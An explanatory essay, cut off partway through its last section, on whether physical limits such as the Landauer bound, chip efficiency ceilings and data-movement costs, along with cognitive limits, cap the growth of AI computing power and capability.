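# Do Physical and Cognitive Limits Bound AI Progress?

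## What would it mean for AI progress to have a limit?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the attempt to make computers do work that people do by thinking, such as translating a letter or writing a program. Today's leading systems learn from examples. Developers start with a large network of adjustable numbers, called a model, and train it on enormous amounts of text, images and other data. Whenever the model gets an example wrong, a training procedure adjusts the numbers slightly to improve its answer. Such models have improved quickly since the early 2010s. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on advanced AI, companies have announced data centres worth hundreds of billions of dollars because they expect further improvement.

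Hardly anyone thinks AI can keep improving forever. People disagree about how capable it can become, what would stop it from improving further, and how soon that would happen.

### Two arguments with a gap in each

The case for a levelling-off goes like this:

1. Physics is finite.
2. The people who design machines have finite minds.
3. So technology cannot advance without bound.
4. So AI will level off.

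The physical argument is hard to dispute. Scientific American's *The Fundamental Physical Limits of Computation* (1985) states that a computation is a physical process whether it is performed by electronic machinery, an abacus or a brain. The argument from finite minds is weaker than it seems, since people pool their work across generations and build tools to think with. But finite physics alone would rule out endless advance.

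If AI progress has a limit, it follows that improvement will stop at some level on some date, but this is uninformative. People who argue from a limit that AI will level off usually mean that it will do so soon, before it can do some particular thing that others hope for or fear. That conclusion needs a further premise, that *the ceiling lies near or below the capability in question*. Knowing that no weightlifter can lift an unlimited weight, for example, doesn't help us guess whether one can lift a suitcase. Anyone who relies on the argument also has to say which capability they mean, because a ceiling could easily sit above "programs as well as a good engineer" and below "outthinks every scientist alive".

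*Exponential AI takeoff is a myth*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum by a writer with a doctorate in computational neuroscience, grants that a limit would come too late to matter if AI reached it only after using up the resources of the universe. The post places the limit at about the level of human knowledge, give or take a factor of ten, and spends most of its length defending that claim, as it should. One reader replied that the curve would flatten, but far above human level, since neurons fire at most about a hundred times a second and a human head has to fit through a birth canal. Both expect growth to stop, but they disagree about what AI will be able to do. In a December 2025 essay, the computer scientist Tim Dettmers argues that the limit is near, based on the physics of chips and the rising cost of each further gain.

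The opposing argument has the same build:

1. People have declared many limits on technology, and engineers have since passed them.
2. AI has improved steadily for years.
3. So AI will go on improving.

This conclusion doesn't follow from the steps either. Some declared limits fell and others held, so the argument needs the extra premise that AI resembles the cases in which the limits fell. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows how much the conclusion depends on the choice of case. It includes four scenarios for 2030 that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, considers plausible, and pairs each with a precedent. The precedent for a stall is passenger aircraft, whose speed rose from 1930 to 1960 and then stayed at about 500 knots. For a slowdown it is antibiotics, which researchers discovered rapidly from the 1940s to the 1960s, until the existing methods had yielded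 their easy finds. For continued progress it is Moore's law, the doubling of computing power on chips about every two years, which ran for five decades. For acceleration it is DNA sequencing, where new methods made progress speed up between 2000 and 2020.

Each of these technologies improved steadily for a time. Someone who predicted in 1960 that airliners would keep getting faster, because they had for thirty years, would have been wrong almost at once, while the same kind of prediction about chips a few years later would have held for half a century. The two cases can't be distinguished from the record alone, so anyone who expects AI progress to continue has to explain why AI is more like chips.

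The two conclusions can also both be true. AI could have a ceiling and still improve for decades on the way to it.

### Three kinds of limit

Aeroplanes are useful again here, because all three kinds of limit apply to them at once, at very different heights.

A *hard limit* is a bound set by a law of nature or a mathematical theorem, which no design can pass. The speed of light, for example, limits both aeroplanes and the signals inside a computer. Computers also face other hard limits, such as the Landauer limit, the minimum heat released by erasing one bit of information. According to *Hempel's dilemma and the physics of computation*, once a computer reaches the limits set by the constants of nature, no human ingenuity can produce a faster one. Today's most powerful computers run far below that point, and *Ultimate physical limits to computation* adds that there is no guarantee designers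 will ever reach it.

A *limit of a technique* bounds one way of doing something, but a different technique may exceed it. Propellers lose efficiency as their blade tips approach the speed of sound, so propeller aircraft stopped getting faster and jets took over. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* attributes the airspeed record to three or four generations of engine, each improved until it reached its limit and a better one replaced it.

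A *practical limit* comes from cost, supply, time or regulation. The 500-knot speed of airliners is an example. Physics and jet engines allow faster flight, since Concorde carried passengers at more than twice that speed until 2003, but too few people would pay for the fuel and too many objected to the noise.

Markov (2014), in *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation*, calls a limit *loose* when it lies so far above current practice that it constrains nobody, and *tight* when practice comes close to it. The speed of light is a loose limit for airliners, which travel at about a millionth of it at 500 knots, and it has never mattered to anyone who designs them. Computing has a similar but smaller gap between physical limits and practice. Markov compared two physicists' calculations, which left room for another 150 and 600 years of Moore's law, with the semiconductor industry's consensus,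 which gave it 10 to 20 years on technological and economic grounds. Markov finds that reasonably tight limits are rare.

He also advises engineers who run into a limit to find out what it assumes. For example, "no aircraft can fly faster than this" may turn out to be true only of aircraft with propellers. Much of the argument over AI is about whether a proposed limit applies to AI in general or only to the way it is built now.

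### A limit on what, and on whom?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* identifies three inputs that drive AI progress: computing power, data, and better algorithms, which come from research. Chips, electricity, good text and able researchers can all run short. Such a shortage limits the inputs, but it is easy to mistake for a limit on what AI can do.

Limits on AI's inputs and limits on its capability can each occur without the other. OpenAI's GPT-5 probably took less computing to train than its predecessor GPT-4.5, and it does better on a range of tests, so a developer who can't get more chips may still get a better model. Capability can also stop improving while inputs are plentiful. *The Singularity May Be Near* (2017) gives the example of checkers. Researchers have solved the game, meaning that they have worked out the best possible play, and no computer of any size can improve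 on that. The forum post about exponential takeoff includes both kinds of limit. It describes limits on computing, algorithms and data, which are inputs, and it also claims that the world is too unpredictable for any intelligence to foresee, which would be a limit on capability.

A limit could also apply to either the machine or its makers. Physics limits what any computer can do, but human minds are finite too, so a machine might be physically possible without anyone being clever enough to design it. That limit on the makers lasts only as long as the makers stay the same. I. J. Good pointed out in 1965 that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at every such activity could design better machines than people can. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) starts from this argument. If Good was right, the finite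 minds in the argument for a levelling-off would at some stage no longer be human, though they would still be finite.

### The units

To say how far off a ceiling is, people need something to count. The basic unit is the *FLOP*, one floating-point operation: a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. *Training compute* is the total number of FLOP that developers spend on training a model. The largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, a one followed by 26 zeros. A chip that performs a million billion FLOP every second would need about 3,000 years for that. A hundred thousand such chips, working without a pause, would need about twelve days. (Real runs take weeks or months, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data.)

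Numbers like these are easier to compare in *orders of magnitude*, or factors of ten. A thousandfold increase is three orders of magnitude, and a doubling is about 0.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth in training compute for the largest models at fivefold a year, or about 0.7 orders of magnitude.

Counting FLOP alone misses improvements in algorithms. *Effective compute* is computing power adjusted for better software. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, counts one physical FLOP in 2025 as one effective FLOP. If software later does the same job with a tenth of the arithmetic, each physical FLOP counts as ten. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms double effective compute roughly every nine months, which works out to growth of about 2.5-fold (0.4 orders of magnitude) a year. Other estimates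 range from twofold to sixfold a year.

A *scaling law* is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its data and its training compute. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), the previous edition, uses the term more broadly, for any systematic relationship between such inputs and performance. Usually, each tenfold increase in compute cuts the error by about the same fraction. If that fraction were 10 per cent (an invented figure), an error of 100 would fall to 90, then 81, then about 73. Each step would take ten times as much compute as the one before and reduce the error by slightly less. Researchers fit these formulas to past training runs, and no theorem proves them, so a scaling law doesn't set a hard limit or guarantee that the next run will follow it.

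Estimating a model's ability from its error is even less precise. Davidson and colleagues estimate that jumps as large as those from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4, successive language models from OpenAI, have recently each taken about a thousand times more effective compute.

The last term, *S-curve* or sigmoid, describes a whole path that starts close to exponential and flattens towards a ceiling. An epidemic follows this path, with cases multiplying while nearly everyone is still healthy and growth dying away as fewer people are left to infect. In the standard version, the logistic curve, the growth rate falls in proportion to how much of the ceiling the quantity has reached. It has fallen by only 1 per cent when the quantity is at 1 per cent of the ceiling, and by a tenth at 10 per cent. Nearly all the visible flattening happens in the last factor of ten, so the early part of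 an S-curve looks much like an exponential with no ceiling.

### Turning a distance into a date

With these units, a claim about how high the ceiling is becomes a claim about when AI would reach it:

**years to the ceiling = orders of magnitude left ÷ orders of magnitude gained per year**

Growth factors from different sources multiply, so their orders of magnitude add. Davidson and colleagues multiply 4.2-fold yearly growth in computing by threefold growth from algorithms and round the result to tenfold growth in effective compute, or one order of magnitude a year.

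Suppose, purely for illustration, that the ceiling is ten orders of magnitude above today's level and that progress covers half an order of magnitude a year.

| Invented case | Orders of magnitude left | Gained per year | Years to the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 10 | 0.5 | 20 |
| Ceiling is really ten times lower | 9 | 0.5 | 18 |
| Ceiling is really ten times higher | 11 | 0.5 | 22 |
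| Ceiling as estimated, half the pace | 10 | 0.25 | 40 |

If an estimate of the ceiling is wrong by a factor of ten, the date when progress reaches it shifts by two years, the time progress takes to cover one order of magnitude. An error of only a factor of two in the pace shifts that date by twenty years. So for a distant ceiling, whether the pace will hold matters far more than whether physics allows ten times more or less computing.

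A large error in the estimated ceiling can change when progress would reach it by many years. *GATE* assumes that better software can contribute at most five orders of magnitude beyond the 2025 level, while Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025), a research note that its publisher labels as rough, estimates about twelve. At 0.4 orders of magnitude a year, software would reach the lower limit in about 12 years and the higher one in about 30.

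The formula also assumes a constant pace, which there is no particular reason to expect. Forethought notes that diminishing returns or regulation could slow progress long before it meets a physical limit. Progress could also speed up if AI systems take over more of the research. A tenfold error in estimating the ceiling matters more when the ceiling is close. If one order of magnitude remains and AI gains one each year, the ceiling is a year away, but if the ceiling is actually ten times lower, AI has already reached it. Practical limits are usually closer than physical ones, so a forecaster who expects chips or electricity to run short needs a much more precise estimate of the ceiling than one who reasons from the speed of light.

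## How much computing do the laws of physics allow?

Physics sets a minimum on the heat a computer gives off, and maximums on how fast it can work, how much it can store and how quickly its parts can exchange signals. Some of these limits already influence how engineers lay out chips, while others are so far from being reached that no designer will ever need to think about them.

### The heat of erasing a bit

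A bit is a physical object with two possible states, such as a speck of silicon that is either charged or uncharged. To erase it, a machine puts it into one fixed state, say 0, whatever it held before. The trouble is that the basic laws of physics never let two different pasts merge into the same present. Some trace of whether the bit was a 0 or a 1 has to survive, and if no other part of the computer keeps it, it ends up in the random motion of nearby molecules, which is heat. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, worked out the minimum in 1961:

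**least heat per erased bit = kT ln 2**

Boltzmann's constant k, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin, converts temperature into energy. T is the temperature in kelvins, and the factor ln 2, about 0.693, appears because the bit had two possible states. At 300 K, the temperature of a warm room, kT ln 2 is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 300 × 0.693, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules. One joule, enough to lift an apple by a metre, would be enough to erase about 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

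*A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales* (Gurses, 2026) describes a test in which Bérut and colleagues set a microscopic bead in one of two wells. The more slowly they did this, the closer they came to Landauer's limit. Refrigerating the computer doesn't get around the limit, because the work of pumping the heat out into a warm room cancels the saving. The limit therefore depends on the temperature of the place where the heat finally goes.

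Real chips are still far from the Landauer limit. According to Gurses, the semiconductor industry's roadmap gives 6.5 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules for one switching event in a fast chip of 2023, about 230,000 times the limit, or 5.4 orders of magnitude above it. The energy of a switching event has fallen by 11.7 orders of magnitude since the vacuum tubes of 1950, so engineers have covered about two thirds of the distance to the limit, counted in factors of ten.

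A fast and reliable machine can't achieve all of the remaining third. A switch that gives off only kT ln 2, the Landauer limit, is just twice as likely to go forward as to slip back, which makes it too unreliable for arithmetic. Errors become rarer as the switch uses more energy. Gurses calculates that a switch that flips ten trillion times a second and goes wrong about once in the age of the universe would give off roughly 100 times the Landauer limit. This isn't a hard limit, because a switch that moves slowly enough can be just as reliable while giving off little more than kT ln 2.

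### Speed, memory and distance

In *Ultimate physical limits to computation* (2000), the physicist Seth Lloyd asked what a one-kilogram, one-litre computer could do if only the laws of physics limited it. Under quantum mechanics, a system with average energy E needs at least πħ/2E seconds to move from one state to a fully distinguishable one, where ħ, the reduced Planck constant, is about 10⁻³⁴ joule seconds. The computer can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations a second. A kilogram can supply at most mc², or 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, which gives 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second. Dividing the energy among more gates doesn't raise this total, because each gate then works more slowly.

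For comparison, Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2023, has 80 billion transistors and runs at 1.83 billion clock cycles a second. If a tenth of the transistors switch in each cycle, the chip performs about 1.5 × 10¹⁹ switches a second, 31 orders of magnitude below Lloyd's figure.

No one is going to close that gap. To use all its energy, the computer would have to turn its whole mass into radiation, and Lloyd compares the inside of its memory to a thermonuclear explosion. Even if it made only one error in ten billion operations, removing the errors would take 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the output of the Sun. Lloyd also calculates that a less extreme computer, which stores one bit on each atomic nucleus of ordinary matter, could perform about 10⁴⁰ operations a second. *Fundamental gravitational limitations to quantum computing* also accounts for gravity, which lowers the first computer's limit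 by three to nine orders of magnitude and the second's to 10³⁹ operations a second.

Heat would rule out even the milder machine. If each of its 10⁴⁰ operations per second erased one bit at room temperature, it would need at least 2.9 × 10¹⁹ watts under the Landauer limit, more than 200 times the sunlight that the Earth absorbs. Lloyd's limit concerns the energy a machine must hold while it works, which it could in principle recover afterwards, whereas Landauer's concerns energy it loses as heat. A computer that erases bits will reach Landauer's limit long before Lloyd's.

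The Bekenstein bound, named after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein, limits memory. A sphere of radius R containing energy E can hold at most 2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits, where c is the speed of light. For a kilogram in a sphere ten centimetres across, the bound is about 10⁴² bits. Lloyd estimates that his litre of radiation could hold far fewer, 2 × 10³¹, and one bit per nucleus would give about 10²⁵. Only a black hole reaches the bound, and a one-kilogram black hole would be so small that it could hold only 4 × 10¹⁶ bits. Lloyd's limit and Bekenstein's are both loose in Markov's sense.

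Unlike the other limits, the speed of light is one that chip designers already have to work around. Light travels 16 centimetres in one clock cycle of an H100. At 5 billion cycles a second, it would travel 6 centimetres per cycle, not much more than the width of a chip. Signals in real wires are slower, so they can no longer cross a whole chip in one cycle.

Markov cites a 1988 result by the computer scientist David Fisher that turns this into a limit on parallel computing. In t steps, a signal can reach only the processors within a distance proportional to t. On a flat chip, the number of processors within that distance grows as t², and each can do at most t steps of work, so together they do at most about t³. A job that takes one processor a trillion steps therefore needs at least about 10,000 steps on a flat chip, however many processors it has. Stacking processors in three dimensions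 lowers this to about 1,000. Markov counts Fisher's result among the few reasonably tight limits. It restricts how much extra processors can speed up a single job, though a bigger machine can still do more jobs at once.

Heat is therefore the limit that matters for the total amount of computing, so the useful measure is how many operations a chip can perform per joule.

### The ceiling for ordinary chips

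Nearly all chips use CMOS, a technology in which silicon transistors hold each bit as electric charge and lose almost all of the charge's energy as heat when the bit changes. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates how many FLOP per joule such chips could ever reach. It assumes 4-bit numbers, about the shortest that researchers have proposed for training AI models, because arithmetic on short numbers takes less energy.

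They began with the transistors, whose energy use per FLOP is the heat per switch multiplied by the number of switches. For the heat, they took the Landauer limit and added one to two orders of magnitude for reliability. (The paper gives the limit as 4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, which is kT without the ln 2, but the error is too small to matter here.) Together with other published estimates, this gave them a range of 3 × 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁸ joules per switch. For the number of switches, they looked at a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. It needs 368 transistors, or perhaps 300 with a tighter design, and since only about a tenth of a chip's transistors typically switch at once, that leaves 30 switches per FLOP. A real chip needs many more transistors to direct the work, so they allowed for up to 3,000 switches. If only switching used energy, a chip could reach between 3.3 × 10¹⁴ and 1.1 × 10¹⁸ FLOP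 per joule.

Wires come next. To send a signal, a chip has to charge a wire, and the energy this takes grows with the wire's length, with its capacitance (how much charge it takes up per volt) and with the square of the voltage. Capacitance per centimetre has barely changed since 2007, and Ho and colleagues allowed for a tenfold improvement at best. They expected the average wire, now about 240 nanometres long, to shrink to somewhere between 12.5 and 190, and the voltage to fall from about 0.7 volts to between 0.1 and 0.6. With at least one wire for every transistor that switches, these ranges multiply out to roughly 10¹³ to 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule. (The paper's own table has a top value ten times lower, which doesn't match the ranges beside it.)

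Transistors also leak current when idle. In an older design, leakage from 80 billion transistors would waste 520 watts, as much as a small heater uses. The fin-shaped transistors that manufacturers adopted in the 2010s cut that to about a hundredth of a watt, so Ho and colleagues left leakage out of the final sum.

The energy per FLOP is the energy used for switching plus the energy used for wires. Because every input is a range, the estimate comes from repeatedly drawing random values from all the ranges and measuring the spread of the results. The central estimate is 4.7 × 10¹⁵ four-bit FLOP per joule, with a standard deviation of 0.7 orders of magnitude, so the true ceiling could easily be five times higher or lower.

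The H100 performs about 1.4 × 10¹² FLOP per joule on 16-bit numbers. The energy needed to multiply two numbers grows roughly with the square of their length, so a 16-bit FLOP takes about 16 times as much energy as a 4-bit one. The ceiling for 16-bit numbers is therefore 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, 207 times what the H100 achieves.

The estimate is generous in treating the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits as typical, since real chips spend much of their energy moving data over longer distances. By the figures Ho and colleagues collected, a 16-bit FLOP uses about 150 femtojoules (a femtojoule is 10⁻¹⁵ joules), sending one bit across the chip uses 600, and fetching one bit from separate memory uses about 5,000. A chip with perfect arithmetic and ordinary memory would therefore fall well short of the ceiling. But the 200-fold figure is a limit only for CMOS as engineers build it now.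 It leaves out light-based connections, carbon nanotubes, analogue circuits and designs that compute inside the memory, any of which might do better.

Chips have used up some of the room for improvement since 2023. In March 2025, Forethought took 10¹³ FLOP per joule as the current figure, seven times the H100's. That figure is for 8-bit numbers, however, and by the square rule the change from 16 bits to 8 could account for a factor of four. Shorter numbers won't help for much longer, since a chip that works with 4 bits can halve them only twice more. The switches themselves are improving slowly. In the roadmap figures that Gurses cites, the energy per switch falls from 0.65 femtojoules in 2023 to 0.40 from 2028 and 0.33 from 2033, about one halving in ten years. If chips are to keep up their earlier pace, most of the gain will have to come from better layouts, shorter distances between processor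 and memory, and circuits built only for AI.

### Software, chips and sunlight

More computing can come from more efficient chips, a larger number of chips, or better software. In a rough note from March 2025, Forethought estimates how far each could go if physics were the only obstacle, measuring the result in effective compute.

Forethought adopts the 200-fold estimate for chips, rounding it to 2 orders of magnitude. It then estimates what a different technology could achieve near the Landauer limit. A FLOP on 8-bit numbers turns two numbers into one, so it erases at least 8 bits, which Forethought rounds up to 10 to allow for intermediate steps. At 3 × 10²⁰ erasures per joule, that makes 3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per joule, about 6.5 orders of magnitude above the 10¹³ of 2025. Forethought's headline figure is 6 orders of magnitude, including the 2 from chips.

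The estimate for chip production depends on energy. Data centres use 1 to 1.5 per cent of the world's electricity, and AI accounts for 10 to 20 per cent of that, so AI chips use 0.1 to 0.3 per cent of the world's electricity. Forethought supposes that this share could grow a hundredfold and that solar power on Earth could multiply the energy people capture by about 3,000. Together these would multiply the energy available to AI chips by 300,000, or about 5 orders of magnitude. Capturing the Sun's whole output from space would add another 9 orders of magnitude.

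People now use about 1.9 × 10¹³ watts, according to Gurses, and the Earth absorbs 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. Forethought's 3,000-fold increase would take nearly half of that sunlight, counting the light that falls on farmland and oceans. Physics permits such an increase, and Forethought claims only that it is physically possible.

Software contributes the most, about 12 orders of magnitude, but this estimate has the weakest support. Forethought estimates that a human brain does 10²⁴ FLOP of computing over a lifetime of learning. (A brain that performed 10¹⁵ FLOP a second would reach that total in about 30 years.) It compares this with a hypothetical GPT-6, not the model that OpenAI later released under that name. This model would need 10²⁹ FLOP of training if the jump from GPT-4 to GPT-6 were as large as the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4. If it then got as much use out of each computation as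 a person does, it would have needed 100,000 times as much computing as a person to learn. Better software could therefore save at least 5 orders of magnitude.

Forethought expects further savings because the brain is not a perfect learner. People spend little of their lives in focused study, and they learn nothing from much of what they see and hear. The brain's design came from evolution's blind search and was constrained by the need to fit in a body. The large differences between people also suggest that the typical brain could be better. Forethought adds 4 to 10 orders of magnitude for these reasons, based on work by Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden. This brings the total to between 9 and 15, with a midpoint of 12.

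All three sources together come to about 23 orders of magnitude on Earth and 32 with the whole output of the Sun.

### How much of this survives scrutiny?

The range of 4 to 10 comes from guesses. In the discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson says he asked various people how far learning could improve beyond the brain's level and had others review the answers. He calls the results "especially speculative" and agrees that a much wider range would be fair. In another discussion, he uses about 10 orders of magnitude for all of software instead of 12.

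The first 5 orders of magnitude are also open to question. That figure is based on needing a training run about a thousand times larger than 10²⁶ FLOP, a level the largest runs have probably passed. If a model trained on 10²⁷ FLOP matched a person, the gap between machine and human learning would be 3 orders of magnitude, and the total for software would fall to between 7 and 13. The 10²⁴ for a child's learning also leaves out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped the brain. This affects how hard the savings are to find more than whether they exist, because a developer who found an equally good design once could use it for every later model.

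The chip figure is more clearly flawed because it assumes ten erasures per FLOP, far fewer than any known circuit needs. Ho and colleagues counted at least 30 switches for a 4-bit multiplication, so an 8-bit one should need about 120. Forethought also assumes each erasure uses only the Landauer minimum, with no extra energy for reliability, which Ho and colleagues estimate adds one to two orders of magnitude. With both corrections, an extremely good conventional chip would reach between 2 × 10¹⁶ and 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per joule. The possible improvement over the 2025 level shrinks from 6.5 orders of magnitude to between 3.3 and 4.3.

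These differences affect when chips would reach their efficiency limit. Ho and colleagues cite a finding that the efficiency of graphics chips, the type used for AI, doubled about every 2.7 years over the 15 years before 2023. A 200-fold gain takes 7.6 doublings, or about 21 years at that pace, so CMOS would reach its limit around 2044.

| Ceiling on efficiency | Gain left | Years at one doubling every 2.7 years |
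|---|---|---|
| CMOS, low estimate | 40-fold | 14 |
| CMOS, central estimate | 200-fold | 21 |
| CMOS, high estimate | 1,000-fold | 27 |
| Landauer limit, corrected for reliability and real circuits | 2,000-fold to 20,000-fold | 30 to 39 |
| Landauer limit as Forethought uses it | 3 million-fold (6.5 orders of magnitude) | 58 |

The pace of improvement is as uncertain as its limits. If whole chips improved only at the rate the roadmap projects for single switches, the 200-fold gain would take nearly 80 years. A limit on efficiency would not stop total computing power from growing, since anyone with enough money and electricity could keep adding chips.

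Even the most conservative version of the estimate leaves 6 orders of magnitude, a millionfold increase in effective compute. It assumes that today's largest models already match a person, which leaves 2 orders of magnitude between them and human learning. It adds 2 for CMOS, 2 for a hundredfold rise in AI's share of present electricity, and nothing for learning better than the brain. Forethought's estimate of 23 orders of magnitude could be off by a factor of a trillion in either direction, and it would still be hard to argue that physics is about to stop AI progress.

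### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that erased nothing could in principle use less energy than the limit. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann had supposed that every logical step must dissipate at least kT ln 2 of energy, but Landauer showed that this is true only of steps that destroy information. An AND gate, for example, takes in two bits and puts out one. If the output is 0, nobody can tell whether the inputs were 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 0.

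A *reversible* gate keeps enough information in its output to recover its input. The Toffoli gate, for example, takes in three bits, leaves the first two unchanged, and flips the third only if the first two are both 1. If the third bit starts as 0, it becomes the AND of the first two, and no information is lost because those two bits are still there. Charles Bennett, also at IBM, showed in 1973 that any computation can be done in reversible steps. In his method, the computer works out the answer, copies it, and then runs the calculation backwards to return its working memory to a blank state.

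Takahashi and Hayashi (2026), in *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence*, point out that a machine with an endless supply of blank memory could record any amount of information with almost no heat, because it would never have to erase anything. But preparing that memory takes energy somewhere else. The Landauer limit still applies to a machine that reuses its memory and keeps what it learns.

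There are several reasons why nobody sells reversible AI chips:

- They have to run slowly. The energy a reversible circuit loses falls as it slows down, so a useful machine would need many more circuits to do the same work in the same time.
- Errors still have to go. Each correction erases information and costs at least kT ln 2.
- Reversible logic doesn't help with wires. Markov puts the share of energy that conventional chips lose in wires and the amplifiers along them at 30 to 60 per cent.
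- CMOS circuits would need a substantial redesign, Ho and colleagues note, so that differences in signal delay didn't spoil the careful timing.

Superconductors, which carry current without resistance when they are very cold, have come closest. Gurses cites an experiment at 4.2 K in which each switching element gave off 1.4 × 10⁻²¹ joules, half the Landauer limit at room temperature. But a refrigerator needs at least 70 watts to remove one watt of heat at 4.2 K, and small ones need up to 10,000. With cooling included, such circuits use between 0.1 and 100 attojoules (10⁻¹⁸ joules) per operation, compared with 650 for an ordinary switch. They would still be worth having if engineers could build them at scale, but Markov noted in 2014 that this was apparently not possible.

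Forethought leaves reversible computing out of its estimate of 6 orders of magnitude and says only that the technology might raise the limit. That seems right, because physics doesn't forbid reversible computing, but too little hardware exists to estimate how much it could add.

### What the brain proves

The human brain is a kilogram or so of ordinary matter that runs on about 20 watts, and it can write proofs and run companies. The laws of physics therefore can't limit machine intelligence to below the human level. It is harder to tell whether they allow intelligence far above that level, or whether evolution has already achieved most of what they allow.

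Evolution can get close to the Landauer limit. Gurses calculates that a ribosome, the molecular machine that assembles proteins, uses about 9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules for each bit of the genetic instructions it carries out. That is about 32 times the limit, compared with 230,000 times for a transistor.

How energy-efficient the brain as a whole is depends on how much computing it does, which nobody knows very well. In a 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, Joseph Carlsmith judged it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP a second would be enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software, with plausible figures from 10¹³ to 10¹⁷. At 10¹⁵, the brain gets 5 × 10¹³ FLOP out of each joule, which is about 35 times better than an H100 and about 100 times worse than the CMOS ceiling of Ho and colleagues. The H100 is already more efficient than the brain if the true figure is 10¹³.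 At 10¹⁷, the brain is at the CMOS ceiling, and silicon as engineers use it now could never be much more efficient.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, argued in 2022 that the brain is not far from the limit for conventional computers, which erase bits. He accepts that reversible and quantum machines could eventually beat that limit. He thinks the Landauer figure alone is the wrong measure because any working computer also needs energy to make bits reliable and to move them, and nerve fibres lose energy moving bits just as metal wires do.

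His critics doubted that computing must use this much energy. One of them estimated the minimum for multiplying two 8-bit numbers at less than 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, by counting roughly the Landauer limit for each of the 16 input bits. Cannell replied that this ignored reliability and the wiring that any real multiplier needs. Forethought's estimate of ten erasures per FLOP is weaker for the same omissions, and Cannell has the stronger argument for present technology. It is less clear that connections must always use so much energy, because the losses he describes occur in electrical wires and nerve fibres, and light-based connections might avoid some of them.

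If Cannell is right, hardware that matches the brain's efficiency will have little room left to improve, and AI couldn't get far ahead of people through better chips alone. But this wouldn't limit gains from software, and AI doesn't have to match the brain's efficiency to match its abilities. Ho and colleagues estimated that an H100 cost about $30,000 in 2023 and used about $3,000 worth of electricity in five years, so its owner could tolerate a lot of wasted energy. A brain is also limited to the energy one person gets from food, while a data centre that draws 100 megawatts uses as much power as five million brains. Even if the data centre were a thousand times less efficient than a brain, it could do the work of 5,000 brains.

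## What could stop the growth of computing power sooner?

Computing power is still far below its physical limits, so anyone who expects it to stop growing soon has to identify a nearer obstacle. Tim Dettmers, of Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for AI, thinks there are several. In his December 2025 essay *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, he gives the scaling of AI "maybe one, maybe two more years". (AGI is artificial general intelligence, AI that can do whatever people can.) He helped develop methods for running models on 4-bit numbers, so he knows how much chip makers have gained from using shorter numbers.

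### The cost of moving data

A processor can work only on numbers stored physically close to it, where there is little space. The rest are stored in larger, slower memory further away. Dettmers says the resources needed to move them grow with the square of the distance. Smaller transistors make arithmetic more efficient but help much less with movement, so designers now give almost all of a chip's area to memory. He says a company could easily build a chip that performs 10¹⁹ FLOP a second, but no memory could supply it with numbers fast enough.

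Energy figures from Ho and colleagues imply that a chip must do more than 500 FLOP with each 16-bit number it fetches from separate memory before arithmetic uses as much energy as fetching. Training can reach this ratio because it consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers. Multiplying two tables that each have n rows and n columns takes about 2n³ FLOP and moves 3n² numbers, including the results, or about 2n/3 FLOP per number. Arithmetic and data movement therefore use equal energy when n is about 800, and large models use tables thousands of numbers wide.

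Answering one user at a time is much less efficient. To produce each word, the chip fetches each number it needs from the model and does only about two FLOP with it. Companies avoid this by answering many users at once, so each fetch serves all of them.

Dettmers thinks chip designers have run out of ways to ease the problem. By his account, graphics chips (GPUs) reached their best performance per dollar around 2018, and later gains came from features that can each be added only once:

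- shorter numbers, first 16 bits, then 8, then 4;
- tensor cores, circuits built to multiply small tables of numbers;
- high-bandwidth memory, stacks of memory chips placed beside the processor;
- a hardware unit that moves blocks of data while the processor does other work.

Dettmers expects some further gains from memory, packaging and the way whole racks of chips work together, but he thinks the gains from racks will run out in 2026 or 2027.

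Dettmers also argues that linear progress needs exponential resources. Suppose each equal step in performance takes ten times as much computing as the last. If better chips make computing ten times cheaper between steps, every step costs the same. If chips stop improving, the third step costs a hundred times as much as the first. He thinks AI has just passed from the first situation to the second. He doesn't expect a better model design to help much, because he considers the transformer, the design behind most language models, close to physically optimal.

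The title of Dettmers's essay overstates this argument, which doesn't rule out AI taking over most desk work. He counts a system as AGI only if it can also do physical work, and he expects robots to learn slowly because data from the physical world is expensive to collect. A month after the essay, he wrote that AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, should write more than 90 per cent of code and text.

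### How much are today's chips wasting?

Dan Fu, of the University of California San Diego and the computing company Together AI, replied within a week. According to Together AI's *Research POV* (2025), he argues that leading training runs often use only about 20 per cent of their chips' peak performance, and that *inference* (running a finished model for users) often uses less than 10 per cent. Fu also says today's models are a lagging indicator, because developers trained them on old hardware.

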